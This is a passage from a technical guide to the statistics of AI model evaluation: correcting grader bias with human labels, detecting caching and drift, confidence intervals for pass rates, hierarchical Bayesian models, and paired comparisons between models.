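Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the grader passes 15% of wrong answers and fails 2% of right ones. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 64.8%. With 100 questions, an observed score of 64.8% gives an interval from 55% to 74%, which contains the true value of 60%. With 10,000 questions, the interval narrows around the wrong value, running from 63.9% to 65.7%, and excludes the true one. When the outcome of interest is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false alarm rate is much lower than in this example.

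A panel's average has the same weakness if some of its judges consistently err in one direction. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, give the example of software that records a score of zero whenever it cannot read a judge's output. On multilingual prompts, this happened in up to 33% of cases for the smallest of their 13 judges. Adding judges with the same failure rate does not remove the resulting bias.

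One remedy is to replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. This limits the damage as long as fewer than half of the judges fail at once. However, failures tended to coincide, with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges, and no median can correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

### Correcting model grades with human labels

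An evaluator can have people label a random sample of the answers, use those labels to estimate the grader's bias, and subtract that estimate from the grader's average score. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of applications to AI evaluation.

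Suppose that a model grades the answers to all n questions and people label m of those answers, chosen at random. The corrected estimate is

(average model grade on the n − m unlabelled answers) + (average of human label minus model grade on the m labelled answers).

Because the labelled answers are a random sample, the model's expected average grade is the same on both sets of answers, so it cancels. Only the expected human label remains, however the grader errs. The variance of the estimate is

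(variance of the model grades)/(n − m) + (variance of the differences)/m.

The first term is tiny when the model has graded thousands of answers. The second is small when the model usually agrees with people, since most differences are then zero.

Suppose, for example, that the same grader scores 10,000 answers and people label 200 of them. The grader passes 64.8% of the unlabelled answers. In the labelled sample, people pass 120 answers and the grader passes 130, because it wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 2. The grader's pass rate in that sample is therefore 5 points too high, and subtracting this error gives a corrected estimate of 59.8%. The standard error is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 56.1% to 63.5%. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and it would take about 665 labels to match the corrected estimate's precision.

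A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model grades in both terms by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. At a weight of 0, the model grades drop out and only the human labels count, which protects the evaluator against a useless grader. With the best weight, the m labels are worth

m / (1 − r²(1 − m/n))

labels, where r is the correlation between human and model grades. In the example, r² is about 0.73, and the 200 labels would be worth about 710.

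Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the method in simulations and built it into evalstats, an open-source Python package. When r² was 0.4, the correction made each human label worth 1.57 labels on average. At 0.2, the gain was 6% in the worst case. Arawjo therefore recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the grader below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test, and evalstats reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

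Some current graders would fall short of this standard. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If people preferred the first and second answer about equally often, that agreement corresponds to an r² of 0.13, which would make each human label worth at most 1.16 labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

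The correction is still needed when a model's grades agree closely with people's. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and ran standard significance tests on the uncorrected grades. On five-point rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement between model and human grades was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. This is likely because a grader with little random noise makes any difference easier to detect, including one that its own bias created. On pass/fail grades, higher agreement reduced false positives, but their rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81.

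In one of Arawjo's simulated examples, the grader rewards long answers. A new prompt improves the quality of written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the raw grades change by −0.08 points. The evaluator can correct for this bias without knowing that length causes it. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

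The method depends on how the evaluator collects the labels. People must label a random sample, because a sample of easy or suspicious cases would give the wrong correction. If the evaluator adjusts the grader's prompt, they must use separate data, or the grader will look more accurate on the labelled answers than it is on the rest. PPI also treats the human labels as the truth, so any bias the labellers share remains in the result.

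### Hidden dependence between runs

An evaluator can account for errors shared through a passage or grader because the groups are known in advance. Software can also link runs without the evaluator noticing. Many evaluation programs store model responses in a cache to avoid paying for the same request twice. If repeats retrieve a stored response, they are copies of an earlier run, so K of them provide only as much information as one.

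The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program, Inspect, avoids this by storing each repeat under its own number, according to UK AISI's *Caching*. Users can turn this protection off with one setting. Even with it on, a user who enables caching and reruns the whole evaluation within a week will by default get the old answers. The evaluation tool described in Strands Agents' *Result Caching* looks up stored results by test case name, so rerunning a case with the same store does not call the agent.

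Copied answers are usually easy to find, since long answers sampled at temperature 1 almost never match word for word. Prompt caching by model providers does not produce copies, because it reuses the processing of the input and the model still generates a new answer.

Drift, a change in the model or its servers during the evaluation, is harder to detect. One check is to compare averages of K runs on the same question from different days. Averages of independent runs should have 1/K of the variance of single runs. If the averages vary much more than that, the runs within each day share a source of error.

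This check casts doubt on one report of drift. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend, but they attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages to daily and weekly cycles, with a swing of 14 points. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the runs were independent, the averages would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The published figures imply an observed variance of about 0.0069, which leaves almost no variance for cycles to explain. They also tested about 87 frequencies at the 5% level and found six peaks, when about four would be expected by chance.

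*Agents of Discovery* (2025) found fairly stable results from GPT-4.1 over five days, although the servers responded faster at the weekend. Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread runs evenly over a week is still sensible, because it takes little extra effort and protects against other kinds of drift.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests would probably go to the same server as the first. An evaluator's runs could therefore share the fault, and averaging them would not remove the resulting error. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting.

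Providers also replace models without telling every user. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a test that uses few tokens, with prompts for which a model's two most probable first tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one every time. They monitored 53 low-cost services for 23 days, taking three samples a day on each of up to five prompts, and detected lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. The test detects changes to a model but does not measure whether its scores have changed.

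An evaluator can check for a change in scores by comparing early runs with late ones. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, includes a permutation test of this kind. The evaluator calculates the difference between the average scores of the first and second halves of the runs, then shuffles the order of the runs within each question thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the scores probably drifted. Shuffling within questions prevents differences in difficulty from causing a false alarm. The protocol also records the model version with every request, which helps the evaluator work out when a change happened.

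Comparing early and late runs cannot reveal a fault that lasted for the whole evaluation. Detecting one requires a trusted reference, such as a copy of an open-weight model on the evaluator's own hardware. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a two-sample test, in which the evaluator collects responses to the same prompts from the service and the reference copy and checks whether both sets could come from one distribution. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that takes one response per prompt from the service and about 100 from the reference copy, then ranks the service's response among them by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Outside evaluators have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service with its own earlier responses.

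## Confidence intervals for pass rates

Evaluators usually compute a confidence interval for a pass rate with the normal approximation, but it can fail badly on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a model with a true pass rate of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

### Five ways to calculate an interval

Suppose a model answers each of n questions once and gets s right, so the observed rate is r = s/n. If the questions are independent draws from the population, s has a binomial distribution, and any particular sequence with s successes has probability p^s(1 − p)^(n−s), where p is the true rate.

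The normal-approximation interval is

r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

Using r in place of the unknown p introduces little error when the two are close and neither is near 0 or 1. But after 20 successes in 20 trials, r(1 − r) is zero and the interval has no width. After 17, 18 or 19 successes, the interval's upper limit is above 100%.

Edwin Wilson published a way around this substitution in 1927. Every candidate value of p has its own standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson score interval contains all the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from r. Its limits are the two solutions of (r − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n, which are

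( r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

When the observed pass rate r is 1, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 20 questions that is 20/23.84, or 83.9%, and the upper limit is 100%. The interval still has width, even though the observed results did not vary, because it uses the standard error at each candidate pass rate. For a candidate of 90%, the standard error is 6.7 points.

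The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, replaces the bell curve with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of s or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of s or fewer is 2.5%. For 20 successes in 20, the lower limit solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%. The upper limit is 100%, since no rate makes 20 or fewer successes unlikely. Coverage is at least 95% for every p, but it is usually higher, because s can only be a whole number and the two tails rarely add up to exactly 5%. Guaranteeing this coverage makes the interval wider.

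A Bayesian evaluator instead starts with a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before the test. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Multiplying it by the probability of the results gives the posterior distribution, which here is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). A 95% credible interval cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the posterior probability that p is below x is x²¹, so the limits are 83.9% and 99.9%. The lower limit is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's because the prior raises the exponent from 20 to 21, as one more success would. The upper limit is always below 100%, so the interval can never contain the true rate of a perfect model. The narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior avoids this problem and runs from 86.7% to 100%.

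To calculate a bootstrap interval, the evaluator draws n results at random, with replacement, from the n observed ones and averages them. They repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the interval. If all twenty observed results are successes, every average is 100% and the interval again has zero width.

These are the 95% limits for three possible scores on a 20-question test, in per cent:

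| Method | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 49.9 to 90.1 | 85.4 to 104.6 | 100 to 100 |
| Bootstrap | 50 to 90 | 85 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 48.1 to 85.5 | 76.4 to 99.1 | 83.9 to 100 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 45.7 to 88.1 | 75.1 to 99.9 | 83.2 to 100 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 47.8 to 85.4 | 76.2 to 98.8 | 83.9 to 99.9 |

The intervals differ modestly at 14 passes out of 20. At 19 out of 20, the lower limits of the first two methods are about nine percentage points higher than those of the others. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals and intervals that extended above 100% in real results, both on a 20-question tool-use test and on the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME exam.

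### How often the intervals contain the true rate

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true pass rates. They drew 100 rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This produced 80,000 tests, and they repeated the process five times. For every test, they calculated all five intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

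With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For the same even spread of true rates, a direct calculation gives average coverage of about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for three. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals had coverage close to 95% at every test size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

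Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, which produce intervals with no width. When true rates are evenly spread, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so half of all results on a three-question test are 0 or 3 out of 3. On a 100-question test, only 2 in 101 results are perfect or zero, but they account for most of the missing 2.5 points. A model whose true rate is near 50% would hardly ever get such a score on 100 questions, so its intervals would be more reliable than average.

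The simulation also favours the Beta interval, because a Bayesian interval has exactly the nominal coverage on average when true rates come from the same distribution as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, while keeping the uniform prior. For the clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew.

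Arawjo also compared a wider range of methods on tests of 15 to 100 questions, using both artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. He recommends the Wilson interval for the average of pass/fail scores. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case, and he advises against them for tests with fewer than 100 questions.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, with each group's success rate varying around the model's overall rate. On small tests, neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one that Miller recommends gave correct coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals do not account for groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the nominal level across test sizes. The Bayesian model assumed the process that generated the data, so the simulation favoured it. Changing the distribution of overall rates did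 little harm to its coverage, but the spread between groups still came from the distribution it assumed.

When two models answered separate sets of questions, the normal-approximation interval for the difference in their rates also had too little coverage on small tests. The Bayesian alternative draws thousands of rates from each model's posterior, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Its coverage was close to nominal at all four test sizes. The Bayesian method also did best when both models answered the same questions, where paired tests are appropriate.

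### The disagreement with Miller

Miller recommends the normal approximation for any evaluation with finite-variance scores and a large number of questions. One formula then covers pass/fail results, partial credit and averages over repeats. For grouped questions, he adjusts the standard error. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but object that evaluators increasingly use small tests because questions that challenge the best models are expensive to write. Large tests are also often divided into small ones. For example, FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because it depends on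 the context, and argue that methods that work at every size are just as easy to use.

The choice between the normal approximation and the Wilson interval often matters little for a single pass rate on a medium-sized test. HumanEval, one of the tests in Miller's examples, has 164 programming problems. If a model solves 137 of them, the normal approximation gives 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson gives 77.1% to 88.4%. If it solves 160, the normal approximation gives 95.2% to 99.9% and Wilson gives 93.9% to 99.0%. The two intervals differ more as scores approach 100%, and a Wilson interval takes only one line of code, so Bowyer and colleagues have the better case here.

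Their advice on complicated data is easier to dispute. Miller's adjustments to the standard error require no assumption about how difficulty varies between questions or groups, but they need many independent groups. A Bayesian model can work with a handful of groups if its description of that variation is roughly right, but so few groups give the evaluator little data to check it.

### Intervals for repeated runs

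The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta formulas treat every result as a draw from one binomial distribution. An evaluator who runs each of n questions K times therefore cannot use all nK results in these formulas for the population target.

On a large test, the standard error of the n question averages gives a valid confidence interval. The evaluator can also bootstrap the interval by drawing n questions with replacement, keeping all K results for each one, and averaging them. Repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% interval.

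After drawing questions in their bootstrap, Zhou and colleagues also resampled the runs within each one. This counts part of the random variation twice, because the original question averages already include it. The effect is small in their data. With GPT-4.1's variances and five runs per problem, the interval is about 2% too wide.

Resampling questions has the same weakness on small tests as the ordinary bootstrap. One remedy is to use the Wilson formula with the effective sample size in place of n. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, with five runs on each of 20 questions, and rho is 0.74, the median in the LeetCode experiment. The 100 runs are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. The Wilson interval is 72.6% to 96.8%, compared with 82.6% to 94.5% for 100 independent runs. The method depends on an estimate of rho, which is imprecise when n is small. Arawjo's evalstats package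 has its own version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but he has left its validation to future work.

For the fixed-set target, the standard error depends only on V_w. If the runs on each question all agree, the estimate of V_w is zero and the interval again has zero width.

Clopper-Pearson can serve as a fallback when all five runs succeed on all 20 questions. The probability of this result is the product of the questions' success rates p_i, each raised to the fifth power. For a given average rate p, that product is largest when all the rates are equal, so it is at most p¹⁰⁰. Setting p¹⁰⁰ to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 96.4% for the average rate on these 20 questions. For the population of questions, the lower limit is 83.2%, the same as with one run per question, because the model might always pass some questions and always fail others, in which case the extra runs add no information.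 Only an assumption about how p_i varies across questions can raise that limit.

Some questions about a fixed set of problems concern more than the average, such as what share of the problems a model solves at least half the time. A common shortcut is to treat each observed rate r_i as the true rate p_i and bootstrap the result. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) reports that this gave too little coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings. Chance can put r_i on the opposite side of one half from p_i, and the bootstrap does not correct for that.

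Ye's alternative starts with every possible distribution of success rates and discards those that would make the observed counts too unlikely. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the target among the remaining distributions. Its coverage is at least 95% for any number of questions and repeats. But on real results with up to 128 runs per problem, it was wider than a competing interval without that guarantee. For the share of problems that a model could ever solve, the method gives only a lower limit, because a problem with no successes so far may still have a tiny success rate.

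### Hierarchical models

One Bayesian approach to repeated runs gives each question its own prior. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a uniform prior for every question. If the model succeeds in s_i of K runs on question i, the estimate of p_i is

m_i = (s_i + 1)/(K + 2),

and the estimated score is the average of m_i over all questions. Its variance is the sum of m_i(1 − m_i) divided by n²(K + 3). Both formulas apply to the fixed-set target and need no simulation.

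With few repeats, the prior can outweigh the results. If a model passes all 20 questions with one run each, every m_i is 2/3, so the estimated score is 66.7%. Its standard deviation is 5.3 points, and the normal interval that Hariri and colleagues use for large tests would run from 56% to 77%. The prior is uniform for each question, but applying it separately to 20 questions amounts to a strong belief that their average is close to 50%. If every run succeeded, five runs per question would raise the estimate to 85.7%, and 80 runs to 98.8%.

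Hariri and colleagues designed the method mainly for ranking models, and the shift does not change the order of models with the same number of runs. They recommend the method as a replacement for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In their experiments with 11 models, the method's ranking on one mathematics competition settled after about 44 runs per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. On another competition, it settled after 27 runs, compared with 49 for pass@k.

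With a uniform prior, the method ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so these results support averaging rather than Bayesian statistics in particular. The reference ranking also came from average scores over 80 runs, which gave averaging an advantage over a metric that measures something else.

A hierarchical model avoids the arbitrary prior on each question by estimating how the questions vary. It has three levels:

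1. The number of successes on question i has a binomial distribution with K runs and rate p_i.
2. The rates p_i come from a common distribution, such as a Beta(a, b) distribution.
3. The parameters of that distribution, here a and b, have priors of their own.

The evaluator then calculates the joint posterior for a, b and all the p_i. This usually has no exact formula, so a program draws thousands of combinations of these values, each in proportion to its posterior probability. For the population target, the evaluator calculates the mean of the common distribution, a/(a + b), in each draw. For the fixed-set target, they average the p_i in each draw. The middle 95% of the results for each target is its 95% credible interval.

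Partial pooling estimates each question's pass rate from both its own results and those of the other questions. The more runs a question has, the less the others influence its estimate. If the distribution estimated from the other questions is Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 90%, a question with no successes in five runs gets an estimate of (9 + 0)/(10 + 5), or 60%. With no successes in 50 runs, the estimate falls to 15%.

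*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The package works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so normal distributions can describe the variation between questions, subject areas or models. The evaluator specifies the model and checks that its priors imply plausible scores. The program then runs four separate chains of random draws. Once the evaluator has checked that all four have settled on the same distribution, they read off the intervals and, if necessary, compare alternative models by how well each should predict new data.

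Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the package on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the questions would give an overall score of 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 65%, halfway between the two scores. This mostly reflects a different target, with both areas counting equally, rather than a better estimate. An evaluator who wants that weighting can average the two scores.

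A similar non-Bayesian method, the generalized linear mixed model, estimates the common distribution without putting priors on its parameters. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, recommends it to evaluators and applies it to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals when the method's assumptions fitted the data.

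The mixed model also separated the variance within a test into variation between runs and variation between questions. The models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical validity. Their results on the table task varied less between runs but more between questions than those on the logic task. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the population error less on the table task.

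A statistical model cannot make up for a shortage of questions. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted a mixture of Beta distributions to five runs on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They used it to predict results over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed. Their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals contained the values from 80 runs for all 20 AI models, but this was an easy test because those values came from the same 30 problems, while the intervals also allowed for a different choice of problems.

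### What the prior costs

A prior can make an interval narrower, but it also moves the interval towards the evaluator's expectations. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one. Suppose the old version got 99 of 118 questions right and the new one gets 20 of 20. If the evaluator counts the old results in full, the interval for the new version runs from about 79% to 91%, compared with 83.9% to 99.9% under a uniform prior. If the new version's true rate is 95%, the narrower interval excludes it.

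In a hierarchical model, the prior on the variation between groups matters most when there are few groups. Luettgau and colleagues' example has only two subject areas, and under their prior an area's log-odds typically differ from the average by about 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%. The actual scores of 47% and 84% are each about 0.9 from their midpoint in log-odds. Thousands of questions were enough to outweigh the prior, but with 20 questions per area it would have pulled the two estimates close together.

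*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper whose models are available in the same package, reports that hierarchical models have an advantage on small samples. Their estimates of how much reasoning helped agents were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. This stability is useful, but a prior makes estimates more stable whether or not the prior is right. Refitting the model with a wider and a narrower prior shows how much the result depends on the prior.

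### How laboratories report uncertainty

Many evaluations still do not include confidence intervals. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. He also notes that two common industry tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, do not calculate uncertainty.

Developers who report uncertainty calculate it in different ways. Meta's Llama 3 report gives normal-approximation intervals for many tests. According to Miller, it uses the pass/fail formula even for tests with partial credit, where the intervals tend to be too wide because r(1 − r) is the largest variance possible. OpenAI's open-source evals framework bootstraps its standard errors, while Inspect calculates them from the observed spread of scores.

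Some studies also use hierarchical methods. In *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, people played learners and experts rated the conversations. Each person assessed every system several times, and the report used Bayesian hierarchical regressions to account for these repeated assessments. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how search and other settings change models' answers, gives each prompt its own baseline in a mixed model and reports 95% intervals.

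Readers also have to check whether an error bar shows a standard error or a 95% interval. Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets after the score, as in "65.5% (0.7%)". A range of one standard error on either side covers the true value only about 68% of the time. The 95% margin is about twice as wide, or about 1.4 points in this example. Arawjo prefers to print the 95% interval, because standard errors assume a normal distribution and encourage overconfidence.

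Even specialists can compare standard errors with 95% intervals as if they were the same. Luettgau and colleagues plot ordinary standard errors beside the 95% intervals from their hierarchical model and conclude that the standard errors understate the uncertainty. But converting the standard errors to 95% intervals gives nearly the same ranges as the hierarchical model. Claude's 47% on 1,257 coding questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, which corresponds to a 95% interval of 44.2% to 49.8%, while the hierarchical model gives 44% to 49%. For reasoning, the ordinary interval is 83.1% to 84.9% and the hierarchical model's is 83% to 85%.

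## Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators often compare two models' scores to find out whether a new model beats the old one or whether a change in training helped. If both models answer the same questions, repeated runs can reduce the error of the difference between their scores far more than the error of either score.

### What cancels in a paired difference

Suppose models A and B each answer the same n questions K times. The evaluator subtracts B's average score from A's on each question, then averages the n differences. Each difference is the gap between the models' true success rates on that question plus random error from running each model only K times.

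A question that is hard for both models lowers both success rates, so the shared difficulty drops out in the subtraction. What remains is the variance of the gap in true rates from question to question:

V_d = V_b(A) + V_b(B) − 2 × (covariance of the true rates).

If both models have the same V_b, this equals 2V_b × (1 − correlation). It is zero when A is better than B by the same amount on every question.

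Luck does not cancel. The two models' runs are independent, so their covariance on a given question is zero and their variances add. For the population target,

variance of the difference = (V_d + V_w(A)/K + V_w(B)/K) / n.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, with V_b = 1/12 and V_w = 1/6 for each model and a correlation of 0.9 between their true success rates. Then V_d is 2 × 1/12 × 0.1, or 1/60. With one run per question, luck adds 1/3 to this variance, and the standard error is √(0.35/100), or 5.9 points. With 20 runs, luck adds 1/60, and the standard error falls to 1.8 points. The table compares these standard errors, in points, with those for a single score and for two models that answer separate sets of 100 questions.

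| Repeats per question (K) | One model's score | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Twenty runs reduce the variance of a single score by a factor of 2.7, close to the limit of 3, and the variance of the paired difference by a factor of 10.5, against a limit of 21. Pairing or repeating alone achieves little, because repeats reduce only the variance from luck, which is most of the variance in a single run, and pairing reduces only the variance from differences in question difficulty. If A leads by 4 points, the 95% interval for its lead runs from −7.6 to 15.6 points after one run per question, and from 0.4 to 7.6 after 20.

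The evaluator can calculate this interval without knowing the correlation. The standard error is the standard deviation of the n question-level differences divided by √n. For the fixed-set target, V_d drops out of the formula, so pairing makes no difference.

Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 points on the programming test HumanEval and by 2.7 on the multilingual test MGSM, but the paired 95% intervals for both leads include zero. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics test, and the interval for that lead, 1.2 to 3.8 points, excludes zero.

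An evaluator who controls the sampling software can also cancel some of the random variation by giving the models the same random numbers, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, so models with similar probabilities tend to pick the same token. Two identical models would give identical answers and so get exactly the same score. Sharing random numbers does not change the expected difference in scores.

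On computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this method needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters with the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The method requires access to token probabilities and currently works only for models with the same vocabulary. It also changes win rates when a judge compares answers in pairs, which can alter the ranking of three or more models.

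### Measurements on real pairs of models

How much repeating questions helps depends on how similar the models are. Wang gathered millions of graded answers from many tests and compared every pair of models on each test, for a total of more than 100,000 pairs. Some of the data, such as the leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified, had one answer per question, while on MATH500 each model answered every question about 1,000 times.

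When models had answered each question more than once, Wang split the variance of each difference into V_d and a part due to the two models' luck. Estimating V_d requires the same correction for leftover luck as estimating V_b. In a check with five answers per question, estimates of V_d without this correction were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, randomness in the models' answers usually contributed more to the variance than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from this randomness. The CRUXEval results at temperature 0.2 were an exception.

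The total variance with one run per question was also predictable, because it was close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score on one question. The standard error of a single score is therefore a rough guide to the standard error of a paired difference. Wang explains this with a simple model in which both systems have the same success rate on every question and most of these rates are near 0 or 1. If the rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, V_d is zero and the variance from the two models' luck adds up to exactly p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at an average score of 50%. The 100-question example has 0.33, so it somewhat exaggerates the luck in a typical comparison.

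For HumanEval, Wang gives these approximate figures for two models that score about 50%:

| Method | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

A difference is significant here if its 95% interval excludes zero. "Averaged" means the evaluator has run each question enough times for most of the random variation between runs to cancel out.

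The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per question, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. After averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it was 3.5 standard errors from zero. The choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as luck, so the formula predicts a rise to about 3.6. The average describes a stretch of training rather than any single checkpoint.

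Developers often judge such experiments by plotting both scores during training and checking whether the curves stay apart. Every point uses the same questions, so the plot shows the variation due to luck but not the error from the choice of questions. Wang accepts this method only when luck is the larger source of error, as it was here.

A statistically significant difference in average scores may also be unimportant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough runs will make the difference significant, yet a majority vote over many answers would bring both models close to 100%. The model with the higher average can even be the less useful one. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B's average is five times higher, but if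 a reliable checker can recognise correct answers, A will solve every question after enough attempts, while B will still solve only half. Wang's measurements all come from tests of correctness, so the balance between variation from luck and variation from the choice of questions may differ on safety tests.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If two models are equally good, a 95% interval for the difference wrongly excludes zero 5% of the time. That error rate is a poor guide to the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Evaluators usually aim for a power of 80%.

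An observed difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is δ, the observed one falls above δ − 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For 80% power, that point must lie at 1.96 standard errors, so

δ = 2.8 × standard error.

Inserting the paired standard error and solving for the number of questions gives

n = 2.8² × (V_d + V_w(A)/K + V_w(B)/K) / δ².

In the example with a correlation of 0.9, 100 questions are enough to detect a difference of 16.6 points with one run per question, or 5.1 points with 20 runs. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,050 questions run once each, or about 290 questions run 20 times each. The second plan needs almost twice as many runs but less than a tenth as many questions.

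Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions when chance variation in their answers adds no error, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. He uses a V_d of 1/9 for success rates with a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, which lowers the requirement to 727.

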